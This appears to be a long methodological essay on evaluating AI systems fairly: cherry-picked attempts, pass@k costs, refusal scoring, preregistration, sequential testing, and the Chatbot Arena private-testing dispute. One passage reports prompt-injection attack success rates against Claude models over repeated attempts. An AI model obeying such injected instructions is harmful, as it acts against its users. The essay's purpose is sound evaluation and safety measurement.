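System A is more accurate than System B when it answers, but it answers far fewer questions. Which one is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, A scores $45-5\lambda$ and B scores $70-25\lambda$. B wins if $\lambda$ is below 1.25, and A wins if it is higher. The evaluator should set the penalty before seeing the results, since the choice of penalty can determine the winner.

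Even this comparison may be unfair to B, which answered many questions that A skipped. If B gives a confidence rating for each answer, the evaluator can look at the 50 answers with the highest ratings. If 48 of those are right, B is better than A even at A's coverage.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the error bars. The number of right answers alone would have made Mythos 5.1 look like an improvement.

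Refusals on safety grounds raise the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that can hand a task over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, and attributes the gap to these handovers. Digital Applied (2026) reports that they happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials. When evaluators used Fable 5 through its programming interface, they got a refusal instead of a handover. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* says they could either score the refusal as a failure, which measures Fable 5 alone, or retry the task on Opus 4.8, which measures the two models together. Either is defensible if the report says which was used. Dropping the refused tasks would be worse, because the score would then cover only tasks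 that Fable 5 did not refuse.

Epoch AI calculated that leaving out the tasks it could not run would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on SWE-bench Verified only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### What laboratories report

In 2025, Anthropic published two SWE-bench scores for Claude Sonnet 4. *Introducing Claude 4* reported 72.7% for single attempts. R&D World later noted that the model reached 80.2% with parallel test-time compute, in which the system runs several attempts at once and chooses among them.

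The release notes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 report a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten trials on all 500 tasks. For a separate "high compute" score of 82.0%, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each task, discarded those that broke the visible tests in the repository, and used an internal scoring model to pick one of the rest. The selector used no information from the hidden tests, so 82.0% is a fair score for the whole system. But the notes don't give the number of attempts or their cost, so a customer can't tell how much the extra 4.8 points would cost or rebuild the selector.

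Averaging over several trials continued in 2026. Digital Applied reports that most scores in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were averages over five trials. The comparison with other companies' models is less clear. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models around the start of September 2026, and Marie (*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, 2026) found that such announcements often disclose very little about the sampling strategy, harness or prompts. According to Google's and Meta's methodology notes, many of the figures for rival models came from public leaderboards or from the rivals themselves. Part of OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's figures exactly.

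Reusing published figures is fine if the setup was the same, but often it evidently was not. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. Different retry rules could explain the gap, as could different tools, budgets or benchmark versions, but readers can't tell which from the tables.

Products now offer repeated attempts too. Vaughan (2026) explains in *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can make up to four independent attempts at a cloud task and show them all to the user, who then selects one. An expert who reviews each attempt carefully may get close to pass@4, while someone who accepts the first plausible one may do no better than the single-attempt rate.

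### Safety tests and the worst attempt

A safety evaluator usually needs to know about the worst of several attempts. An attacker who fails can try again, and may need to succeed only once. Even without an attacker, rare failures become likely with enough use. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful output in 1,000 uses. The calculation is the same as for pass@k, with a harmful output in place of a correct one.

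In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. VentureBeat reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance within 200 attempts was 57.1%. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have passed 78.6% within ten attempts. The slower rise suggests that attacks nearly always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Evaluators should therefore measure the risk at the number of attempts they care about, because extrapolating from one attempt can be very inaccurate.

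Anyone who publishes a rate also has to give the number of attempts. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Both figures are for attacks allowed 15 attempts, so they aren't comparable to a single-attempt rate from another test.

A test with no failures doesn't rule out a large risk. If 200 independent attempts are all safe, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1.5% per attempt. At 1.5%, another 200 attempts would almost certainly include a failure.

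False alarms also become more likely with more attempts. An automated judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 200 safe outputs, so a person should read the worst outputs before anyone reports them as failures.

The average rate is still the right measure when harms are small and add up, as with slightly bad advice, but the worst attempt matters when one failure is severe or irreversible.

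### Matching the score to its cost

An evaluator should choose the measure that matches how people will use the system and report it with the cost of every attempt, including discarded ones.

Suppose an attempt costs \$1 and succeeds 40% of the time. Making one attempt per task costs \$2.50 per solved task. Making five attempts at once raises the success rate to 92% but costs \$5.42 per solved task. If the user can instead run the five one at a time, check each result for free and stop at the first success, the success rate is still 92% and the cost falls back to \$2.50. Two products can therefore have the same pass@5 score even though one costs more than twice as much per solved task.

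| Use | Score to report | Cost to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The user runs the system once and relies on the result | Single-attempt rate, averaged over several runs | One attempt |
| The user has a reliable check, and failed attempts do no damage | pass@k | All attempts up to the stopping point, plus the checking |
| The system picks its own answer | Success rate of the picked answer | All attempts, plus the selector |
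| The same job recurs and each failure hurts | pass^k, with $k$ set by the number of repetitions | All $k$ runs, plus the damage from a failure |
| An attacker can retry, or one failure is irreversible | Chance of at least one harmful result in $n$ attempts | What $n$ attempts cost the attacker |

The single-attempt rate is worth reporting in every case, because it lets readers compare systems that made different numbers of attempts.

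CodeMonkeys shows how to report the cost of a complete system. Its run on SWE-bench Verified cost about \$2,300, or roughly \$8 per resolved issue. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) plots pass@3 against recorded cost, so readers can see whether a cheap model with retries beats an expensive one. FML-bench is harder to use in this way because it lists the average tokens and time for one round but reports the best performance from three rounds. Getting that performance would take about three times the listed tokens and time.

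## Fixing the sample before the outputs exist

Correcting a chosen score requires the number of candidates, which outsiders rarely know. An evaluator can often prevent the problem instead, by deciding which outputs will count before any of them exist. A full protocol has nine steps:

1. Name the exact system and its settings.
2. Define the full set of tasks or logged outputs to draw from.
3. Arrange for the evaluator to draw the sample at random.
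4. Fix the number of attempts.
5. Fix the exclusions and the treatment of crashes and refusals.
6. Fix the stopping rule.
7. Commit to the plan publicly.
8. Draw the sample and run the system.
9. Report every attempt.

The mathematics project First Proof has run its test both with and without most of these steps. In February 2026 its organizers posted ten research-level problems with unpublished solutions, and anyone could try them on any system. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it showed "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment", and that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner. For the next ten problems, the organizers ran all the systems themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*.

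### The system and the tasks

A provider can change the model behind a product name, so the name alone does not identify the system. Vaccaro asks researchers to record the exact model version, the sampling settings, the limits on tokens, time and retries, and every prompt word for word. They should also record the date of access if the model runs on the provider's servers.

The evaluator can accept outputs the developer generated, call the system over the internet, or obtain the code and run it. Accepting the developer's outputs is cheap and protects trade secrets, but the evaluator has to trust the developer about everything that happened before the outputs arrived. Abouzaid and colleagues obtained the code and ran each system on a fresh cloud machine in their own account, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. The underlying models still ran on the companies' servers, so a company could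 in principle have changed one unnoticed. Sending the same few prompts before and after a test can catch large changes of this kind, but probably not small ones.

Changes to the list of systems are easier to spot if the list is dated. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on Norwegian law, committed a list of models before the first run and later changed two entries, one of them after a run with 109 samples was discarded. There may have been good reasons for these changes, and readers can ask about them because the paper includes a dated list of amendments.

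The next step is to define the set of tasks. Running a whole benchmark avoids any argument about sampling. If that costs too much, or if the evaluator wants to grade outputs from real use, the evaluator has to define the full set in the plan in a way that others can check, such as all conversations with a product in the first week of March. A developer could still delete embarrassing conversations before the sample is drawn. Gaps in the conversations' serial numbers would reveal this, as would billing records that show more conversations than the log contains.

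Evaluators can skew the set too. Before the second First Proof test, the problem writers tried the problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of these models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The writers also dropped two candidate problems because the models' answers showed that these problems followed quickly from published results. This screening makes sense for a hard test, but the scores then apply to problems that earlier models had failed to solve, not to research problems in general.

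### Drawing at random

If 2% of the outputs in a log are harmful, a random sample of 200 has only a 1.8% chance of containing none of them, while a developer who picks the 200 can easily avoid them all. An evaluator who picks "typical" examples by judgement may also skew the sample, and nobody can check whether they did. The main alternative to a simple random draw is to draw a set number from each group, such as each language or task type. This guarantees that small groups appear, but the evaluator must then weight the groups by their true size to get an overall score.

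Computers draw random samples using a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sample from the same list. Whoever chooses the seed can cheat by trying many and keeping the one that gives the best result. For example, a developer who knows which tasks in a large benchmark its system solves could try 1,000 seeds for a 100-task sample. If the system solves 50% of the full benchmark, it will solve about 66% of the tasks in the best of those samples.

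There are two good ways to get a seed that neither side controls. In the first, each side chooses a secret number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it (explained below). Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum is the seed. The side that reveals last could work out the result early and refuse to reveal its number if the result is unfavourable, so the plan should count a refusal as a failed evaluation. The second way is simpler and anyone can check it: use a public random number that does not exist yet, such as the result of a named lottery on a future date. With either method, the system and the ordered list of tasks must be final before anyone knows the seed. A reader can then repeat the draw, and a different sample means that someone broke the rules.

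Before each run, Sunaryono fixed a rule for choosing seeds. This prevents the author from picking seeds after seeing the results, provided that the author's own records of the order of events are accurate.

### Attempts, crashes and refusals

With a fixed budget and plenty of tasks, trying many tasks once each estimates the single-attempt success rate more precisely than trying fewer tasks several times each. Measuring reliability requires repeated attempts, which also help if the benchmark is small. First Proof allowed one submission per problem but did not limit tokens, so a system could make many internal attempts and pick one, as it could in normal use. Extra attempts outside the rules would show up as missing run numbers or a bill too large for the reported runs.

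When an attempt crashes, the evaluator can count it as a failure, repeat it or exclude it. Counting it as a failure requires no judgment about the cause, but it penalizes a system for someone else's server outage. Repeating it is fairer in that case, as long as the evaluator decides what counts as an outage before anyone has graded the output, and limits the number of repeats. A developer allowed to make that decision could label bad runs as outages. Excluding crashes is the riskiest option because hard tasks may cause more of them, which would leave an easier sample. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in First Proof's second batch, a failed connection to a model left one system without an answer to one problem. The organizers graded 39 submissions instead of 40 and disclosed the reason.

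Evaluators also need to decide in advance how to count refusals. In First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, referees scored each submission from −1 to 1, and a problem without a submission scored zero. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a system called Siege declined to submit five of the ten problems and got three right, which is 30% of all the problems or 60% of its submissions. Someone free to choose between these figures afterwards could make Siege look mediocre or quite good. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring had changed.

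Exclusion rules matter most when they are inconvenient. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), which tests a monitor for a deployed AI agent, had to exclude the most dramatic day in its data, when the monitor began enforcing its decisions. The rules also prohibited calculating a rate from zero cases, so the paper could not report a quiet period as "100% precision".

The whole plan is worth testing on invented outputs before it is locked. In *norregel*, AI agents audited a plan that was already locked and found a wrong answer in the key, an exclusion rule that was only a recommendation, and answer formats that the scoring program could not read.

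### When to stop

Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models, checks after every 100 tasks whether the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result or after 500 tasks. Each check alone has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in five checks is about 14%. It would be 23% if the checks were independent, but is lower because they share data. Pocock (1978) calculated the 14% figure for medical trials in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*.

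| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm if each look uses a 5% test | Level each look needs for a 5% chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

These false alarms favour each model equally often. A developer who stops only when its own model is ahead has about a 7% chance of a false win if it checks the results five times, compared with 2.5% if it checks once.

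Stopping early also inflates the score. For example, a developer might run 100 tasks on a system with a true success rate of 50%, publish the score if it is above 50%, and otherwise run another 100 tasks and publish the average of all 200. Scores published this way would average about 51%, even though each one includes every task the developer ran.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tasks in advance and check the results once, at the end. If stopping early could save a lot of money or prevent harm, the evaluator can plan a fixed number of looks and use a stricter test at each. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* compares with Pocock's, is very strict at first and gradually relaxes. It makes early stopping rare but loses little statistical power if the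 test runs to the end.

The choice between Pocock's rule and the O'Brien–Fleming rule can decide a trial's result. Pocock analysed a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma as if five looks at the data had been planned. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and in 31 of 59 on the other, a difference of 2.06 standard errors. This would have been significant in a single planned test. Pocock's rule required 2.41 standard errors, so the result was inconclusive. The O'Brien–Fleming rule would have required about 2.04, so the result would have been just significant. Both rules limit false alarms to 5%, but only if the evaluator picks one before seeing the data.

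An evaluator who wants to check the results after every task needs a confidence sequence. A standard 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true success rate at one sample size, chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every task, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate. It therefore remains valid no matter when or why the evaluation stops.

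*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version. It divides the allowed error probability $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes, with a smaller share for larger $n$:

$$\delta_n=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

These shares add up to exactly $\delta$. The interval after $n$ tasks is the observed success rate plus or minus

$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}.$$

The freedom to stop at any time has a price, which is a wider interval:

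| Tasks | Normal 95% interval near a rate of 50% | This confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±25.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±12.9 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±7.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±3.4 points |

Better methods give narrower intervals. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) studies several methods, including one based on betting. To test whether a system's success rate is 50%, the evaluator tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with \$1 and bets on each task. The gambler's money grows by half after each success and shrinks by half after each failure. If the true rate is 50%, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches \$20 is at most 1 in 20. After 11 successes and 2 failures, the gambler has \$21.62, so the evaluator can reject 50% at the 5% level, even if the evaluator stopped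 because of this result. The evaluator gets a confidence sequence by repeating the test for every possible success rate and keeping the rates against which the gambler has not reached \$20.

Hsu and Shekhar also tried to use fewer questions by choosing the most informative one next, based on earlier models' results. On some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better. Random order is therefore a reasonable default, and it is easier to audit.

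If the plan is public, readers can usually tell when the stopping rule was broken. If the plan called for 500 tasks and the report covers 430, the difference needs an explanation, and so does a log that continues after the reported end of the test.

### Committing to the plan

The evaluator can publish the plan at the start or keep it secret until the test is over, which may be necessary if it contains the test questions. If the plan is secret, the evaluator publishes a digital fingerprint of it, called a hash, before the test and the plan itself afterwards, and anyone can check that the two match. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that produce the same string. A short plan should also include some random text, since outsiders could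 otherwise hash likely versions until one matched.

The choice of hash function matters. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced that they had predicted the winner with a PlayStation 3, and published a hash of their prediction. They had actually prepared 12 different predictions with the same hash so that they could reveal the right one later, as Stevens explained in CWI's *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president*. They exploited a weakness in MD5, an older hash function. Even with a secure function, a cheat could publish 12 different hashes in 12 places and later mention only one. A commitment is therefore much stronger in a registry that lists everything the same party has registered.

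A matching hash proves that the revealed plan is the same as the committed one. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), this check showed that a document had been rebuilt after its hash was recorded, apparently without bad intent. But the hash does not include a date, so the proof of when the plan was committed is only as reliable as the place where the hash was published.

Recent papers differ a lot in how well they show that their plans came before their results. The plan for *norregel*'s first run has a timestamp ten seconds before the first log that contains benchmark questions, but the author published the plan only later. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes and file times for 16 plans but states that the times come from the authors' own computer and prove nothing. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail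 Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) checked 88 registered predictions against the recorded times of the runs. The prediction came first in 83 cases but not in 2, and the other 3 had no recorded run time. Its repository is private, so readers have to request the server log that would confirm this. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) has the strongest arrangement among these papers. It registered its protocol and hashes of the frozen files with the Open Science Framework (OSF), an independent registry, and its code would not run with any other version of the files.

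Evaluators should also commit to their answers and expectations before they see any outputs. *First Proof* (2026) posted encrypted solutions to its first ten problems before inviting attempts, so its organizers could not quietly change an answer later. For the second batch, each problem's author stated beforehand how hard and how novel the solution was. Richard Schwartz, who set a problem related to Möbius bands, wrote that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved it, all by adapting the proof of a similar result that he had already published. Without his statement, readers would find it harder to judge how impressive these solutions were.

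A commitment cannot reveal attempts that nobody recorded. A developer could run ten versions in private, register a plan for the best one and then present the old result as new. Drawing the tasks after the commitment prevents this, because the private runs cannot have used those tasks. In the earlier example of ten equally good versions and 500 tasks, the 3.2 points that came from luck would disappear on a new sample. The private runs could still help the developer find a better version, which is harmless. A public benchmark with fixed tasks offers less protection, because the developer can learn in private which version happens to suit those tasks.

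### Running the test and reporting it

In the second First Proof test, the teams agreed in advance that the organizers could publish all outputs, logs and code on a set date. A team therefore could not block the publication of a disappointing result. The referees saw random animal names instead of the systems' names, so their opinion of a company could not easily affect the grades.

If publishing every output would reveal private data or dangerous information, the evaluator can deposit the outputs with an independent party and publish only the counts. The report should say how many tasks the evaluator drew and how many attempts started, crashed, ended in a refusal, were excluded, passed, and failed. These numbers have to add up and be reported separately for each system. For seven of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch, at least one of the four systems earned a passing grade, but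 this total combines the systems' results and is no single system's score.

### Preregistration for AI agents

Vaccaro proposes making such plans standard for behavioural experiments with AI agents, such as tests of how they negotiate or whether they show human biases. The proposal lists 31 choices that researchers could adjust until they get the result they want:

| Stage | Choices |
|---|---|
| Model (5) | Family, version, sampling settings, computing budget, fine-tuned or base model |
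| Tools and environment (5) | Memory, tools, placement of instructions, number and roles of agents, timing and batching of requests |
| Prompt (5) | Wording, examples, length of context, retrieved documents, order of instructions |
| Design (3) | Tasks, test items, samples per condition |
| Processing of responses (4) | Parsing, refusals, validity criteria, retries |
| Analysis (6) | Outcome measure, averaging, statistical test, adjustments, number of metrics, outliers |
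| Reporting (3) | Unreported models or conditions, exploratory results presented as planned, undisclosed pilot studies |

Under the template, researchers settle these matters before collecting data and confirm that they have not started collecting it. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment. To show that a result holds across models, they have to list all the models beforehand and report the results for every one.

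The plan can include decisions that depend on early results. For example, researchers may state that they will switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. They must write such rules before the pilot, because rules written afterwards could be a response to the results.

Vaccaro discusses an objection from Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The reply is that low cost makes it easier to try hundreds of versions and report one. Publishing the code lets others repeat the reported version but does not reveal the unreported ones. This reply is convincing for custom-made experiments, but less so for a benchmark with a steady supply of new tasks, because a cheap repeat on those tasks would expose an inflated score.

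Another objection is that researchers can explore first and register afterwards. Vaccaro responds by requiring disclosure of pilot studies, which makes hiding them riskier but still relies on honesty. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses*, for example, discloses 1,504 earlier sessions with AI models and states that these were pilot studies on other subjects or unrelated work.

### Experience in medicine and psychology

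Large US heart trials provide striking evidence for preregistration. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials had registered their main outcome in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

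Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, which registration should prevent, up to 14 of the 25 could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

However, comparing trials before and after a single date can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes. Kaplan and Irvin found that later trials used placebos about as often as earlier ones, so tougher comparisons do not explain the drop. But ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less room to improve results, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

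Psychology has a stricter form of preregistration called the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the difference, though the two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways. Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that the field's very high rate of positive results is hard to square with its low statistical power, since many studies are too small to detect real effects reliably. The rate is probably so high because negative results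 go unreported.

The evidence for registration without such review is more mixed. In psychology, 193 preregistered studies reported positive results about as often as 193 similar studies without preregistration (69% and 68%), although the preregistered studies had larger samples. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones.

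Some researchers also register their trials late or never. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* examined trials in journals that are supposed to require registration in advance. Of 417 trials with the necessary information, 96 were unregistered or were registered only after researchers began measuring the main outcome. Results were favourable in 76% of these 96 trials and in 64% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer for the 35 trials that were never registered, 89% of which reported favourable results, compared with 64% of registered trials.

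The difference between registered reports and ordinary registration suggests that a plan works best when someone else reviews it and agrees in advance to publish the result. An AI evaluator can meet both conditions by comparing the final report with the plan and refusing to let the developer withdraw.

Vaccaro argues that registering a plan in advance need not discourage exploration, a common worry because many interesting behaviours of AI models were found by accident. Researchers can still explore and report what they find, as long as they label it as exploratory, and can then test a surprising result in a new, registered experiment. The main drawbacks are the extra work and occasionally having to report an analysis that no longer seems the best one. Registration may not be worthwhile for a quick internal check, but when a score will decide whether a company releases or buys a system, these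 drawbacks are small compared with the harm of a wrong decision.

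## Running a leaderboard that allows private or repeated submissions

A plan fixed in advance suits a single evaluation. A public leaderboard stays open for years and developers keep submitting new versions, so the operator can't draw just one sample. The operator can still decide how many versions each developer may test, which scores become public and how much the developer learns from each test.

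The best-known dispute over these decisions concerns Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI chat models that lets developers test unreleased models in private. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that private testing gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. Arena's operators accepted some of the paper's recommendations but rejected most of its main claims.

### How votes become scores

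On Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry converts the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the first should win a vote with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

A model that leads a rival by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model that leads by 10 points should win about 51.4%.

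The noise in a rating depends on the number of votes, $n$. Bradley–Terry works with the logarithm of the odds of winning. A vote between two equally good models contributes ¼ unit of statistical information about this quantity, so its standard error after $n$ votes is $2/\sqrt{n}$. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 rating points, which gives

$$s \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The estimated noise in a model's rating is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. These figures come from a formula in an appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The formula treats the opponents' ratings as known, so the true noise is a little larger.

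### Twenty-seven private variants

To find out who was testing in private, the researchers collected about 150 Arena battles a day between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, 27 anonymous models were Meta's, 10 were Google's and 7 were Amazon's. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Meta then released Llama 4, and one public model took second place on the main leaderboard, but the scores of the other variants never appeared.

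The count of 27 is probably too low, because a small daily sample can miss models. But it counts labels, and two labels can belong to the same model, as they did in one of the researchers' own tests. Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows how much the models behind the 27 labels differed.

The paper estimates the benefit of such testing with a simulation. It draws the true ratings of several variants from a bell curve centred on 1,200, keeps the highest, and repeats this 100 times for each number of variants from 1 to 50. The main text puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, while an appendix describes the same graph as showing 50 points for twenty. The two figures can't both be right, because twenty variants must gain more than ten if nothing else changes. With the multipliers given earlier for the best of $n$ candidates, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65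 points between variants and the second about 27. The researchers chose this spread, so neither figure measures what happened on Arena.

The live tests are better evidence. Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, submitted the same version of its model Aya-Vision-8B twice under different labels. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Cohere also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A developer that could publish only the better score would have gained several places each time.

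The paper also criticizes how unevenly Arena data was shared among model providers. It estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of the sampled battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the paper found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing.

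More votes make a model's rating more precise, and more prompts give its developer more data to train on. Testing private variants also gives a developer more prompts. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If a company tests 27 variants and releases the one that people really prefer, its users get a better model, and the model deserves its higher score. On this view, the only bias is the part of the score gain that comes from lucky votes.

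Arena estimated that part by simulating submissions of identical models, starting from real votes. After 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, the best score was about 11 points too high. Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that luck matters less as votes accumulate, and that the paper's simulation mixes luck with true differences between variants. Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release. These votes played no part in choosing the model, so they are as likely to lower its score as to raise it.

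Arena also disputed the live test with identical models, pointing out that the paper left out the scores' margins of error, which were ±27 points for one copy and about ±20 for the other. On fairness, Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed and that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting those that handle images, or two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

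### Real improvement and luck on Arena

The earlier formula, which splits a winner's lead into real and illusory parts, can test both sides. The table applies it to 27 variants, with figures in rating points.

| True spread | Winner's lead over the average variant (3,000 votes each) | Real part | Luck | Luck with only 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 22 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
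| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 | 16 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 | 11 |

With 3,000 votes per variant, luck adds at most about 13 points. Any larger gain must come from true differences in how often people prefer the variants. Arena is right that the simulation does not measure selection bias, because it draws true ratings without voting noise, so the winner is as good as its score.

The paper's appendix makes the same mistake in a formula. It assumes 50 variants with a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, and treats the resulting gain of about 56 points as bias. A more exact calculation gives a gain of 47 points, of which 43 come from real differences between the variants and 4 from luck. According to the appendix, this bias would remain even with unlimited votes, but only the gain from real differences would.

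The two sides almost agree on how many points luck alone can add. For 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each, the appendix gives 17.7 points, but it uses an approximation that is always too high. The exact multiplier gives about 14 points, and Arena's simulation gave 11. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 real Arena matches and found that voting noise alone would let a developer gain 45 points by picking the best of 27. But the typical model in that data had only 163 votes. At 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch, the gain would be about 10 points.

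Arena's figure of 11 points therefore depends heavily on the number of votes. Its current rules allow a model to be rated after as few as 1,000 votes, though it usually collects more. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 50 identical models would score about 25 points too high.

Both sides are partly right about the test with identical models. The margins of error imply that two copies of the same model would typically score about 17 points apart, so the result was ordinary noise, not a sign of a broken system. However, with margins this wide, the higher of the two scores would average about 7 points above the true rating, and overlapping intervals don't prevent that.

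The paper does not show how much Meta gained, which depends on the true spread between Meta's variants. The only hint is the 38-point gap between the two larger Cohere models. If their scores were about as noisy as the smaller model's, the gap is a little over two standard errors, so some of it is probably real. But the paper describes these scores as the extremes of what the two models obtained, so selection may have somewhat inflated the gap.

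Arena replied that any sizeable increase in a score must come from substantial improvements to the model, but this is true only of the model's ability to win Arena votes. If a developer picks the variant that Arena's visitors like best, or trains on their prompts, the model will keep its higher score in fresh votes from the same visitors even if it is no better at anything else.

The paper tested this by training a model on different mixtures of data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose by up to 112% in relative terms, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model, with no human votes. The paper notes that ArenaHard results correlate very closely with Arena's. That correlation was measured on existing models, though, and might not hold for a model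 trained on Arena prompts. The experiment makes overfitting to Arena plausible but can't show how many rating points a model would gain from it.

Whether unequal access matters depends on how a reader uses the ranking. In another of the paper's simulations, a developer whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger rival by testing many variants while the rival submits one. The winning model may really be better, so someone choosing between the two released models can accept the result, but it would mislead a reader who used it to compare the two companies' research.

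### Fresh votes after release

Fresh votes remove luck only as fast as they replace the old votes. If a score averages $n_0$ votes from before the release with $n_1$ votes from after it, the remaining bias is roughly

$$\text{original bias}\times\frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}.$$

Arena's own figure for the bias is 11 points after 3,000 votes. Another 2,000 votes would reduce it to 6.6 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take 30,000 votes beyond the first 3,000. Discarding the old votes removes the bias at once but makes the rating less precise, since a rating based on 2,000 fresh votes alone has a standard error of about 8 points. The operator can publish both ratings, but the one from fresh votes is the fair estimate for a model chosen by its earlier score.

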